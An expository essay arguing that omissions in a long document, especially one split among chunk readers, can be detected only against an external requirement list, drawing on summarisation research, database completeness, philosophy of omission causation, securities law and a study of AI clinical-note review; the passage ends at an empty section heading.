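# Omission relative to unstated requirements: why a text alone cannot show what it leaves out

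## Reading a long text in pieces

An omission is something that a text should contain but does not. Editors, auditors and regulators have always looked for omissions in documents written by other people, and now they also check those written by language models. Omissions are harder to find than errors because there is usually nothing on the page to show a reader that a sentence is missing. They are even harder to find when a document is so long that several readers each take a part and nobody reads the whole.

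A long text can be cut into pieces, called *chunks*, that are short enough for a reader with limited capacity. A *chunk reader*, who may be a person or a language model, sees one chunk and any instructions that come with it, and returns a short report. The *coordinator*, also a person or a model, sends out the instructions and combines the reports without reading the whole text. The reports are *bounded*, meaning each must stay under a fixed length. Otherwise the readers could copy out their chunks, and the coordinator would have to read the whole text.

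### From amplification to current systems

The arrangement comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems on tasks too large for any one person to check. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a method for building a strong overseer out of many limited workers. A human expert breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of a model, and uses their answers to work out an answer to the original question. The model then trains on the answers produced this way and gradually learns to do alone what the expert and the copies did together. The expert can then coordinate copies of the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

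Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking what the largest risks would be in carrying out a design described in a hundred-page document. The expert would look only at small parts of the document, and the question would "hopefully" break down into pieces that depend on less and less of it, ending in isolated facts. Their experiments could not test this, because they used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written algorithm in place of the human expert. The method solved these problems almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers did, but the researchers said the results did not show whether people can decompose realistic tasks.

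Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a version of the idea on whole books. Their model, a fine-tuned GPT-3, could take in 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, while their training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed rule cut each book into chunks. The model summarised the chunks, then summarised the summaries in batches, repeating this until a single summary covered the book. Each summary had a limit of 128 to 384 tokens, depending on its level, so these were bounded reports in the strict sense. During training, raters compared each summary only with its direct input, which was often a set of earlier summaries, so they could work fast without having read the book.

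For the final test, paid readers did read the books, 40 popular titles from 2020. They gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries six points out of seven, though on average the summaries were much worse than human ones. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The model saw only that passage and reported a proposal of marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes such as growing resentment, which a novelist may build from details that are each too small for a chapter summary. Every summary could then be a fair account of its own chapter, and the summary of the whole book would still miss the theme. They left open the question of which tasks people can decompose.

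In 2025 and 2026 developers mostly use three patterns, which *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) describes. They merge partial results up a tree when the order of the text does not matter, carry a running record from chunk to chunk when it does, or let a lead model decide what to delegate. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), for example, a model writes code that splits a long prompt and calls the model again on the pieces. Delegation is also in commercial use. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent whose subagents search separately and return condensed findings.

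Accuracy is now a better reason than capacity to divide a text, since some models accept a million tokens or more. How much accuracy a model loses on long inputs varies a good deal. *PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions whose evidence is scattered through a long document. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which accepts a million tokens, answered 78% correctly with 7,000 tokens of text and 63% with 896,000. At maximum reasoning effort, it fell only from 82% to 79%. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 76% to 34%.

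Their own system is a nearly pure example of a coordinator with chunk readers. The lead agent never sees the document. It sends a query to all the chunk readers at once, each reader returns a finding or abstains, and the lead agent uses the findings to write its next query. With the small Qwen model in both roles, this system averaged 85% across all lengths, compared with 80% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at maximum effort. The lead agent had trained on questions of the same kind, so the comparison somewhat favors this system, but dividing the text clearly did not hurt accuracy.

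### What short reports can settle

Suppose a language model has written a 400-page drug safety file, and the company that commissioned it wants to check it against 50 *requirements* before anyone relies on it. Each requirement states something the file should contain, such as a maximum daily dose or advice on use in pregnancy. At 500 words a page, the file has about 200,000 words. It would fit into the largest context windows, but the company splits it into 40 ten-page chunks and gives each chunk to a separate reader.

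Suppose first that the coordinator asks whether the file mentions liver damage anywhere. Each reader answers yes or no for one chunk, and the coordinator answers yes if at least one reader did. The answer is right as long as no cut splits the only mention. One bit from each reader is enough, however long the chunks are.

A property of a whole text that works like this *composes*: the coordinator can compute it from short reports on the parts. More exactly, let the chunks be d₁ to dₙ, let r be the instruction that turns a chunk into a report, and let h be the coordinator's rule for combining reports. The property P composes if some choice of r and h gives

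P(text) = h(r(d₁), r(d₂), …, r(dₙ))

for every possible text, while every report stays under the fixed limit. For the liver question, r returns one bit and h is "or".

Whether the readers' reports contain the answer can depend on the instruction they are given. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. The obvious instruction, to ask each reader for the second-smallest number in its chunk, can miss the answer. If one chunk holds 1, 9 and 12 and another holds 3, 5 and 7, the readers return 9 and 5, but the answer is 3. If the coordinator instead asks for the two smallest numbers in each chunk, it receives 1, 9, 3 and 5, which include the answer. This second instruction works for any list.

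For tasks without a clean yes or no, Xu and colleagues define a graded version, which is the score of an ideal team divided by the score of the correct answer. The ideal team has the best reports that the format allows and the best available coordinator to combine them. A ratio near 1 means that splitting the text loses almost nothing. If the ratio is far below 1, better readers will not help, because the format of the reports leaves out what the coordinator needs. Two further ratios measure what an actual coordinator loses in combining reports and what actual readers lose on their own chunks. The three ratios multiply to give the performance of the system.

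In their experiments on texts of 128,000 tokens, chunk readers matched or beat the strongest single model on five of six kinds of task. The exception was inferring characters from dialogue, where the connections between chunks were too extensive for partial reports to convey. Anthropic similarly advises, from practice, that multi-agent systems are a poor fit where the agents must share the same context or depend heavily on one another.

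Suppose the coordinator asks whether any two distant passages of the file contradict each other. Chunk 3 gives 40 mg as the maximum daily dose for adults, and chunk 31 advises doctors to start adults on 60 mg a day. Each passage is clear and plausible on its own. Neither reader has seen the other's chunk, and neither has a reason to include this figure, out of hundreds, in a short report.

Any set of instructions can fail this way when the report has a fixed length limit. Suppose a chunk takes a yes-or-no position on each of 100 separate points, and a distant passage takes a position on one of them, which nobody can name in advance. Take two versions of the chunk that differ on that point. The passage agrees with one version and contradicts the other. If both versions led to the same report, the coordinator would receive identical information in the two cases and would have to be wrong in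 one of them. Every combination of positions therefore needs its own report, which takes at least 100 bits. The report has to grow with the number of claims in the chunk, and a fixed limit prevents that.

People can still find contradictions, but doing so takes extra work. A coordinator who suspects the dosing advice can ask all 40 readers for every dose in their chunks, and the answers will then include both figures. Li and colleagues rely on repeated rounds of this kind to connect evidence across chunks. If the coordinator has no specific suspicion, readers can compare the chunks two at a time, which for 40 chunks means 780 pairs.

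Zhang and colleagues tested models on this second kind of work, using questions whose answers depend on nearly all pairs of entries in a list. The input was 32,000 tokens, well within GPT-5's window of 272,000, yet GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the input directly. When it could write code and call models on the pieces, it scored between 58 and 76, depending on how many levels of calls the experimenters allowed. Finding contradictions was not part of the test, but it requires the same kind of comparison. The results suggest that a large window does not by itself remove the need to work through those comparisons.

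### Forty good chunks and a missing subject

In another version of this example, the file has a fault unrelated to the doses, which is that it never mentions use in pregnancy. Everything it covers is accurate and well written. The coordinator has told each reader to report anything wrong or missing, but has not given them the 50 requirements.

The reader of chunk 12 has ten pages on liver enzymes in the clinical trials. The explanations are clear and the figures add up. The pages do not mention pregnancy, but there is no reason they should, and the reader can fairly assume that another chunk covers it. The reader of chunk 13, who has ten pages on drug interactions, can assume the same, as can all the others, so the coordinator receives 40 favourable reports.

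A complete version of this file could differ from it only in chunk 27, where a few pages on pregnancy would replace a rather long treatment of storage conditions. The reader of chunk 27 would find nothing to object to in either version. The other thirty-nine readers would see the same pages and send the same reports. If the reports contain only objections, the coordinator cannot tell the complete file from the deficient one.

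More careful readers would not obviously change this, because none of the 40 readers of the safety file has misread what they were given. The model that turned a dance into a marriage proposal did misread its passage, and a little more context would have corrected the mistake.

The file with no advice on pregnancy resembles the file with two conflicting doses in that every chunk passes but the file as a whole is at fault. A reader with all 400 pages open could find the conflict by comparing the two doses, but it is less clear what that reader would compare to notice that pregnancy is missing. An omission may be another property that does not compose, in which case the remedy is to let someone see more of the text at once, or it may be a different kind of fault from a contradiction between distant passages.

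## Why an omission depends on something outside the text

A reader can notice that the safety file has no advice on pregnancy only by comparing it with some idea of what such a file should contain. That idea might come from a written list, medical training or other safety files, but it cannot come from the file itself.

### The argument

Write D for a document and R for the set of requirements that someone holds it to. The omissions of D relative to R are

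omitted(D, R) = the requirements in R that no part of D meets.

Let D be the safety file. Suppose the company's list, R₁, has 50 requirements, and the file meets all of them except advice on use in pregnancy. Then omitted(D, R₁) contains one item. Suppose the company then decides to publish its pregnancy advice in a separate booklet and removes that requirement from the list. The file is unchanged, but it meets every requirement on the shorter list, R₂, so omitted(D, R₂) is empty.

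Any procedure that takes only D as input receives the same 400 pages before and after this decision, so it returns the same answer both times, and one of those answers is wrong. So no function f satisfies f(D) = omitted(D, R) for every R. This holds however the procedure works, so a cleverer reader or a longer search would not help.

In the earlier proof about contradictions, two different texts produced identical reports but could have been distinguished by longer ones. Here the texts themselves are identical, so showing one reader the whole file does not fix the problem. The missing pregnancy advice is therefore a different kind of fault from the conflicting doses.

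The logic is simple, so a critic would do better to question whether the argument matters in practice. It matters only if people apply different requirements to the same text, which is an empirical question. If everyone applied the same requirements, R would never vary for a given text, and a reader could learn the right answer for each text.

The argument would also lose its force if one standard could serve for all texts. The two simplest candidates are to require every truth and to require none. The safety file does not record what each trial participant weighed at each visit, how many tablets fit in a teacup or how the drug's name is pronounced in Finnish. There are endless truths like these and every text is finite, so no text could meet the first standard, while even a blank page would meet the second.

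A fact is important only for some purpose, so the usual approach of asking only for *important* omissions still depends on something outside the text. A doctor choosing a dose and a lawyer preparing the company's defence would want different things from the same 400 pages, and the pages don't determine which of them will be reading.

This does not make importance a matter of taste. Whether the drug can harm an unborn child is a medical fact, and a company that removed pregnancy from its list without publishing the advice elsewhere would be making a serious mistake. Rereading the file would not reveal the mistake, because it is a mistake about patients. The argument is about where the standard comes from, and some standards can still be much better than others.

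Errors also depend on facts outside the text. If the file gives the wrong maximum dose, a reader has to look up the right one, but the file contains the claim to check. A reader could eventually check every statement in the file against the trial data. To find omissions, a reader needs outside sources for the questions the file should answer, as well as for the answers.

### Completeness in databases and software

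Database researchers need an exact definition of completeness, because a query can return a wrong answer simply by running on records with gaps in them. Corman, Nutt and Savković (2024), in *Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries*, write that to call data incomplete "one must have a conceptual complete reference". They follow earlier work in defining completeness on a pair of databases. The *available* database holds what someone has actually stored. The *ideal* database holds all the facts that the available one should record, and in practice nobody knows its full contents. A query Q is complete when

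Q(ideal) = Q(available).

Their example is an invented database of schools in the Italian province of Bolzano. In the smallest version, the available database holds a single record, for a primary school called Goethe in the district of Merano. The ideal database also holds a record for John, a pupil in class 1 at the school. A query for all primary schools gives the same answer on both databases, so it is complete. A query for all pupils in Merano returns John from the ideal database and nobody from the available one, so it is incomplete. If the school had no pupils yet, the two databases would be identical and the same stored record would answer both queries completely. Inspecting the record therefore cannot show whether the answer to the pupil query is complete.

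Because the ideal database is unavailable, the researchers work from statements about which parts of the data are complete. One statement is that the database contains every pupil who attends school in Merano, and another is that it contains every primary-school pupil who is learning English. From these statements, a program can prove that a list of Merano's primary-school pupils is complete. It cannot prove that a list of those pupils who are learning any language is complete, because learners of German, for example, might be missing. The program doesn't need access to the ideal database, but someone who knows the province's schools has to supply the statements.

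The analogy with texts is imperfect, because an ideal database contains facts and a requirement list contains demands. But someone decides what a database will cover before any records are entered. The Bolzano database has tables for pupils, schools and languages but none for shoe sizes, so a missing shoe size does not make it incomplete. The choice of tables largely determines which omissions count, as the word "important" does for texts.

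Before building a system, software engineers write a specification of what it should do, and they want it to be both consistent and complete. *On the Interplay Between Consistency, Completeness, and Correctness in Requirements Evolution* (Zowghi and Gervasi, 2003) treats consistency as an internal property, meaning that the specification's statements do not contradict one another, and completeness as relative to an external body of knowledge. A specification is complete if everything that people want to be true in a certain context follows from it.

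They conclude that nobody can define or measure absolute completeness, because "the only truly complete specification of something would be the thing itself". Engineers have to settle for sufficient completeness, and what suffices depends on the type of system. For a safety-critical system, the standard might come from a hazard analysis. Other researchers they discuss take it from the goals the system is supposed to serve.

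Zowghi and Gervasi also warn that repairing one property can damage the other. In the safety file, for example, the two passages on dosing conflict, and an editor could remove the conflict by deleting the advice to start adults on 60 mg a day. The file would then pass a check for contradictions, but doctors could no longer learn from it how to start treatment. An editor who adds missing advice may also introduce a new contradiction.

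A requirement list can itself be incomplete relative to something outside it. An auditor who finds that the file meets all 50 requirements has shown that omitted(D, R) is empty for that R. Whether the company should have written a 51st requirement depends on medicine and law, so the auditor cannot determine it from the file and the list alone.

### Omissions and norms

Philosophers came to a similar view by asking whether failing to do something can be a cause. In *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, McGrath (2002) imagines that Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. Common sense counts Barry's failure as a cause of its death. But the plant would also have survived if any one of billions of strangers had watered it, so it seems that either no omission is ever a cause or far more omissions are causes than anyone believes. McGrath rejects both options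 and proposes that causation has a normative component. Barry's failure counts as a cause, unlike the strangers', because he was supposed to water the plant.

The strangers raise the same problem as the endless truths that the safety file leaves out. There are far too many absences, so something other than absence has to determine which ones count. In a later version of the account, McGrath holds that an omission causes an event only if the omitted act would normally have prevented it. "Normal" covers what people ought to do as well as what usually happens. An obvious objection is that causation is a natural relation, and promises are not part of nature. McGrath replies that the objection loses its force once we are clear about the kind of normativity involved.

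Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, tested whether ordinary people judge omissions in this way. In one experiment, 58 people read about an invented ball game in which Zach fails to warn his teammate Harmon about an opponent, who then knocks Harmon out of the game. Half of them read that the rules allowed Zach to talk to Harmon, and half that the rules forbade it. When the rules allowed it, 21 of 29 people agreed that Zach's silence caused Harmon to go out, compared with 7 of 29 when the rules forbade it.

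In another experiment, a machine breaks down after neither Janet nor Kate has oiled it. Oiling it was always Janet's job. In one version Kate was her backup, and 92% of participants said that Kate's failure caused the breakdown. In the other version nobody expected Kate to do it, and only 21% said so.

These experiments have the same structure as the formal argument. Zach is silent and the machine is dry in both versions, so only the norm differs. The ball game is especially close to a case of an unstated requirement because its rules allow Zach to speak but do not require it. Participants had to infer that a good teammate would give a warning.

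Survey answers can reflect what participants think the experimenters want to hear, so Henne and colleagues also used a memory test. In a longer version of the machine story, 136 people read that Kate's not oiling the machine "allowed" it to break down, and later tried to recall the verb. When Kate was the backup, 71% wrongly remembered reading "caused", compared with 48% when she was not. Another experiment, with students, found no sign that more reflective people were less influenced by norms.

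These experiments concern judgements about causes, and someone can believe that Kate omitted to oil the machine without believing that she caused anything. The experiments therefore support the fairly modest conclusion that people use norms to decide which absences matter.

Several philosophers dispute the normative account. Helen Beebee and Tang hold that omissions are not causes, though they can feature in causal explanations. Sara Bernstein treats omissions as possibilities and denies that norms explain why some of them stand out. Henne and colleagues tried to test Beebee's view, reasoning that if people call omissions causes only out of confusion, reflective people should do so less often. They found no such difference among 148 students, but acknowledge that a negative result is weak evidence.

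This dispute makes little difference for texts. If Beebee is right, Kate's failure caused nothing, but the machine still needed oil and somebody still decided whose job it was. If norms play no part in what an omission is, every absence counts equally. The safety file then omits pregnancy in the same sense as it omits the number of tablets in a teacup, and a company that wants a usable audit still has to choose which absences to check for. If Bernstein is right, which absences stand out depends on a comparison with something that might have existed but doesn't, and the text doesn't contain that either.

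### The same notes under two standards

The formal argument matters in practice only if reasonable standards for the same text differ. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a change of standard can matter. It used notes by AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's clinical note from a consultation. Three commercial scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none of them with real patients. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note for errors, including omissions, and rated 5,898 possible errors important enough to review. A panel of models then reviewed these under a strict instruction and upheld 618. On that count, 31% of the notes had at least one error.

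The researchers then took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 judge the same candidates under two instructions. Under the strict one, it was to reject a candidate when in doubt or if rejection was at all defensible, for example because the point was clinically immaterial or the note followed a normal convention. Under the lenient one, it was to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The researchers kept the model, settings, notes and transcripts the same, and set the program to fail if the two prompts differed in any other way.

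Under the strict instruction, 27.8% of the notes had something reportable, compared with 96.5% under the lenient one. The number of candidates upheld rose from 121 to 1,023, and the 1,023 included all of the original 121.

Changing the reviewer had a smaller effect than changing the instruction. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given the strict instruction, flagged 54.8% of the notes. When candidates were counted individually, changing the model shifted the share upheld by about 8 percentage points, while changing the instruction shifted it by about 70.

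These figures cover every type of error, but the effect on omissions can be estimated from the shares Fox and colleagues report. Omissions made up 22% of what the model upheld under the strict instruction, or about 27 omissions. Under the lenient instruction they made up 28%, or about 290, from the same pool of about 400 candidates.

The experiment changed how much a problem had to matter before the model reported it. It did not add or remove named requirements. Neither instruction told the model that a note must record allergies, for instance. For omissions, however, changing the reporting threshold amounts to changing R, because a missing fact too minor to report is one the reviewer does not require.

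An audit of the panel's refusals supports this reading. GPT-5.5 reread 40 refused omission candidates and classified the reasons. In 17 cases the missing fact was not material, and in 9 that kind of note did not require it. These 26 refusals depended on a judgment about what the note should contain. In 10 others the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, and in one it had never been in the transcript. GPT-5.5 considered the remaining three real omissions that the panel had wrongly refused. The sample is small, and GPT-5.5 was a member of the panel, so it was partly reviewing its own decisions. A physician among the study's authors looked at ten of the 40, including the three supposed mistakes, and thought the panel had been right about all three.

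Whether even the ten facts that appeared elsewhere count as omissions depends on the standard. The panel accepted a fact anywhere in the note, but one widely used annotation scheme requires it in a particular place. A note that records a penicillin allergy only in the patient's history meets the requirement "states the allergies" but fails "lists the allergies under Allergies", though both requirements are sensible.

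Under the strict instruction, the panel upheld 32% of the alleged errors in doses and measurements and 25% of the alleged fabrications, but only 6% of the alleged omissions. Fox and colleagues explain that a reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, whereas an omission calls for a judgement about what should have been there. Two kinds of alleged error in what a note does contain, text under the wrong heading and plans written up as if already carried out, were upheld slightly less often than omissions, but they also need such judgements. The first filter for importance may also have affected the categories differently.

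Fox and colleagues decline to call either 27.8% or 96.5% the true rate. Two clinicians, working separately, judged 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but still rejected, and they considered all 13 genuine failures. On those cases, at least, the clinicians' standard was closer to the lenient one.

### Gaps that the text itself shows

Some gaps, however, are visible on the page. The safety file might use an abbreviation it never explains, or leave an entry marked "to be determined". It might mention three reasons for a warning but give only two, or refer the reader to section 14 when it ends at section 13. A reader can find these gaps without a list from the company. Following the software engineer Barry Boehm, Zowghi and Gervasi call a specification *internally* complete if it leaves nothing to be determined and refers to nothing undefined. *External* completeness is a separate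 condition, which requires that no needed information is missing.

Internal gaps show that it would be wrong to claim that a text can never reveal what it leaves out. The formal argument survives, because it rules out only a function that gives the right answer for every R, and with an internal gap the text itself helps to fix R. Write K for the background conventions that readers share, such as the convention that a writer who promises three reasons should give three. Suppose some rule g derives the requirements from the document and these conventions, so that R = g(D, K). Then

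omitted(D, R) = omitted(D, g(D, K)).

Once K is fixed, the right-hand side depends only on D. Given the conventions, a text therefore determines what it omits relative to any requirement that follows from the text and those conventions.

The conventions still matter. The safety file never defines "mg", and readers don't need it to. "To be determined" is a fault in a finished file but acceptable in a draft that the company has sent out for comment. But the argument would be empty if anything could count as a convention. The company could call its 50 requirements conventions, and every omission would then become an internal gap. K should therefore contain only what readers bring to the text without being told by the company.

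Contradictions depend on conventions in the same way. A maximum of 40 mg conflicts with a starting dose of 60 mg only because readers agree on what "maximum" means. An internal gap is therefore more like a contradiction than like the missing pregnancy advice, since anyone who knows the language and has the whole text can find the gap. When the file is in 40 chunks, someone also has to compare the promise in one chunk with the contents of the others.

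Half-truths are harder to classify. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) depended on the difference between a half-truth and a pure omission. Macquarie owned a business that stored bulk liquids, including a fuel oil containing around 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because of a decline in the market for this oil, and its share price fell about 41%.

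An investor, Moab Partners, sued Macquarie under Rule 10b-5(b), a rule against securities fraud. The rule prohibits false statements and the omission of facts needed to make "statements made" not misleading. Moab argued that a separate regulation, Item 303, had required Macquarie to disclose known trends likely to affect its business. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that breaking such a duty is not enough under Rule 10b-5(b) unless the investor can also point to a statement that the omission made misleading.

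In the Court's terms, a pure omission occurs when a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning. A half-truth is a true statement that leaves out a critical qualification. The opinion compares a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. It also gives the example of a seller who mentions two planned roads near a property but not a third that might run through it.

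Even when a statement itself creates the requirement to say more, as a half-truth does, the text alone cannot show what was left out. Once the child has mentioned dessert, his parents can expect a fair account of it, but they would have to look in the kitchen to find out that he ate the whole cake. Similarly, if the safety file reported that no trial participant under 50 suffered liver damage, an alert reader would wonder about the older participants, but only the trial data could show whether the file left out any cases. In both examples, the reader knows what to ask from the text and shared conventions but has to look elsewhere for the answer, just as when checking an ordinary error.

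In U.S. securities law, whether an omission creates liability can depend on which rule applies. The Supreme Court contrasted Rule 10b-5(b) with section 11(a) of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statements that companies file before selling securities to the public. Section 11(a) creates liability for leaving out a fact "required to be stated therein", even if the omission makes no other statement misleading. It relies on an external list of required facts, while Rule 10b-5(b) starts from what the company has said.

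When the case returned to the Second Circuit, the court upheld the dismissal of Moab's pure-omission claims under Rule 10b-5(b) but allowed its half-truth and section 11 claims to proceed (*City of Riviera Beach Gen. Emps. Ret. Sys. et al. v. Macquarie*, 2024). The court later replaced this decision with an amended order in *City of Riviera Beach*, which again upheld the dismissal only in part.

### What a genre brings to mind

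Moab and the US government also argued that reasonable investors know Item 303 requires a company to disclose all known trends in a certain part of its reports. An investor who finds no trend there, they said, will conclude that there is none, so the silence is itself misleading. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because it would make the words "statements made" pointless and turn every omission of a required fact into a half-truth. The Court was interpreting the wording of a rule, and its ruling does not show that investors fail to draw the inference. Readers who know what a type of document normally contains can learn a good deal from what is absent.

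Readers can often tell from a text's genre what it should contain. A doctor who recognises a discharge summary, the document a hospital writes when a patient goes home, expects it to give the diagnosis, medicines and follow-up plans, and will notice if the medicines are missing. The summary does not list these expectations, but it contains enough for the doctor to recognise the genre and remember them. Genre expectations therefore fall between gaps that are visible within the text and requirements that only a particular company knows.

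A reader who knows drug safety files and has the whole file open would probably notice that the pregnancy advice is missing, because such files usually include it. But knowing what these files usually include doesn't tell the reader exactly what this one needs. If the company has moved its pregnancy advice to a separate booklet, the same reader will wrongly report an omission. Suppose also that the company's largest customer runs dialysis clinics, so one of the 50 requirements is a dosing table for patients on dialysis. If such tables are unusual in drug safety files, the reader may never think to look for one. A coordinator could correct each mistake with a sentence, but would need to explain much more to a reader who doesn't know the genre at all.

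People with the same training can also disagree about what their genre requires. Fox and colleagues cite another 2026 study, in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in clinical documentation were real. Their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

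## How a shared requirement list turns omission into coverage

If a company has written down its 50 requirements, the coordinator can send the list to every chunk reader, so the readers don't have to guess the requirements from the genre. A reader can check ten pages for a specific item, such as advice on use in pregnancy, but can't tell from those pages alone whether a 400-page file lacks something.

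### The procedure

Let k be the number of chunk readers and m the number of requirements, here 40 and 50. The coordinator sends the same list to all k readers. Reader i returns one coverage bit for each requirement j:

b(i, j) = 1 if chunk i meets requirement j, and 0 if it does not.

For every 1, the reader also copies out the passage that meets the requirement. The coordinator then combines the bits for each requirement with a logical OR, which gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1:

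c(j) = b(1, j) OR b(2, j) OR … OR b(k, j).

The requirements with c(j) = 0 are the omissions.

Suppose that the file consisted only of chunks 3, 12, 13 and 27, and that the list had five requirements. The readers might return these bits:

| Requirement | Chunk 3 (dosing) | Chunk 12 (liver enzymes) | Chunk 13 (interactions) | Chunk 27 (storage) | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum daily dose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
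| Risk of liver damage | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Drug interactions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Use in pregnancy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Storage conditions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The reader of chunk 13 answers yes twice because the pages on interactions warn that one combination of drugs can damage the liver. All four readers answer no for pregnancy. This is not a fault in any one chunk, and the omission shows up only when the coordinator combines the answers.

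When the readers reported only objections, the complete file and the deficient one produced the same 40 reports. With a shared requirement list, the reader of chunk 27 returns a 1 for pregnancy if the file is complete and a 0 if it is not. This is consistent with the argument that no procedure can find omissions from the document alone, because the procedure now also takes the requirements as input.

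*A Multi-solution Study on GDPR AI-enabled Completeness Checking of DPAs* (Azeem and Abualhaija, 2023) applies the same rule to data processing agreements, the contracts companies sign when one handles personal data on another's behalf. It checks them against 19 provisions of European data protection law and counts an agreement as complete when each provision has at least one span of text that satisfies it. The programs classify every sentence separately, so each chunk is a single sentence. The final report lists the missing provisions, the satisfied ones, and the sentences that satisfy them. Annotators with legal training went through 31,185 sentences by hand and found only 3,387 that satisfied any provision, so most entries in a coverage table are zeros even when the agreement is complete.

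### Why the bits combine

Each requirement works like the earlier question about liver damage. If a text is divided into parts, the whole text covers a requirement when at least one part does, as long as the division doesn't split the relevant passage. This applies to requirements that a single passage can meet. Some others need more than one bit of information about each part.

OR also has three properties that *Verifying Strong Eventual Consistency in δ-CRDTs* (2020), a paper about copies of the same data on several computers, defines for any operation that merges two states. It is *commutative* (order does not matter), *associative* (grouping does not matter), and *idempotent* (merging the same thing in again changes nothing). The coordinator can therefore merge reports as they arrive, and a reader who sends the same report twice does no harm.

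Idempotence also helps with passages that a chunk boundary would split. *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* (2026) gives a model the same fixed set of categories for every chunk of about 30,000 characters, and overlaps each chunk with the next by 2,000 characters so that a passage at the edge of one appears whole in the next. The model may report that passage for both chunks, which would inflate a count of mentions but doesn't change an OR. *A Survey of Distributed Data Aggregation Algorithms* (2011) similarly distinguishes sums, counts and averages, which duplicates distort, from minimums and maximums, which they don't. OR belongs to the second group because the OR of several bits is their maximum.

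How the reports are grouped does not affect the result, so the coordinator can delegate the merging. Eight assistants could each merge five reports, and the coordinator could merge the eight results. Every report, merged or not, would still be 50 bits long, however long the chunks were.

Database researchers call a summary *mergeable* if combining the summaries of two datasets is as accurate as summarising all the data at once. *Moment-Based Quantile Sketches for Efficient High Cardinality Aggregation Queries* (2018) writes the condition, leaving out a parameter for accuracy, as

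S(D₁ ⊎ D₂) = merge(S(D₁), S(D₂)),

where ⊎ pools the two datasets. Coverage bits satisfy it exactly. Prose summaries, such as the book summaries of Wu and colleagues, generally don't. Phillips, Verbin and Zhang (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Number-in-Hand Multiparty Communication Complexity, Made Easy*, study the bitwise OR in almost this setting, with players who each hold a string of bits and can talk only to a coordinator, but they ask how much communication it needs, which is a question about cost.

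Unlike the bits, the quotations would make the reports grow if all of them were passed up the tree. Keeping only one quotation of at most 30 words for each requirement caps a report at 1,500 words of quotation. If the one kept is always from the earliest page, the order of merging still makes no difference. Someone should check the quotations before merging them, because otherwise a worthless one from page 20 could displace a good one from page 300.

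The coordinator should also not combine the 50 results into a single score. A file that lacks only the pregnancy advice would score 98%, which sounds like a pass. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found this problem in a system that checks clinical notes against lists of about 38 facts. Notes with a deliberate omission had an average coverage of 0.929, against 0.953 for the same notes without the omission. A cut-off on the average could barely separate the two groups, but a rule that flagged any missing critical fact worked much better.

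### What silence means in a free summary

Suppose the coordinator keeps the list and asks each reader for a 200-word summary instead, planning to compare the summaries with the list afterwards. If no summary mentions pregnancy, the file may have no advice on it, or chunk 19 may have ten pages on monitoring patients, with one sentence that tells doctors to stop the drug if a patient becomes pregnant. A sensible reader could leave that sentence out of the summary, and the coordinator would then receive the same 40 summaries in both cases.

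With the list, the same reader has to answer the question about pregnancy. A zero now means the reader looked for the advice and did not find it. The reader may have overlooked it, but no longer has to decide whether the advice is worth passing on.

That decision is hard to make from one chunk, because a detail's importance can depend on the rest of the text. The indexing system in *Rethinking Document Indexing for LLM-based Analysis* (2026) therefore reads every chunk twice. On the second pass, the model also gets the combined record from the first, and it recovers details that seemed incidental in isolation. Losses also compound across several levels of summaries. If each of three levels has an 80% chance of keeping a detail, the detail reaches the top only about half the time.

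A coordinator who noticed that readers hadn't mentioned pregnancy could ask all 40 of them about it. That would work, but it amounts to sending the requirement list late, one item at a time.

Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *GAVEL*, offer some evidence on how much the difference matters. They used a list of 26 items that a summary of a civil rights lawsuit should cover where they apply, such as the filing date, the remedy sought and the terms of any settlement. Models summarized 100 cases with all 26 items defined in their instructions. In a separate run, a model read each case in chunks and filled in the list as it went. On average, the filled-in lists captured 28.2 percentage points more of the information in expert summaries than the five best models' own summaries did. The gain was 13.9 points for basic facts about the case, 36.6 for settlements and 45.9 for related cases, which a case file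 may mention only once or twice.

The models that wrote the summaries also had the list, so having it was not enough. But answering item by item may not explain the whole gain, because a filled-in list can hold more than a summary of several hundred words, and the model that filled it in also had shorter inputs to read.

One advantage of free summaries is that they can mention things nobody thought to list. Dou and colleagues found that 78% of the expert summaries contained facts outside the 26 items. A coordinator can keep some of this benefit by asking each reader for a sentence or two of free comment alongside the bits. The coordinator still learns nothing when the comments don't mention a subject, but a comment that mentions something unexpected may be valuable.

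### How reading errors add up

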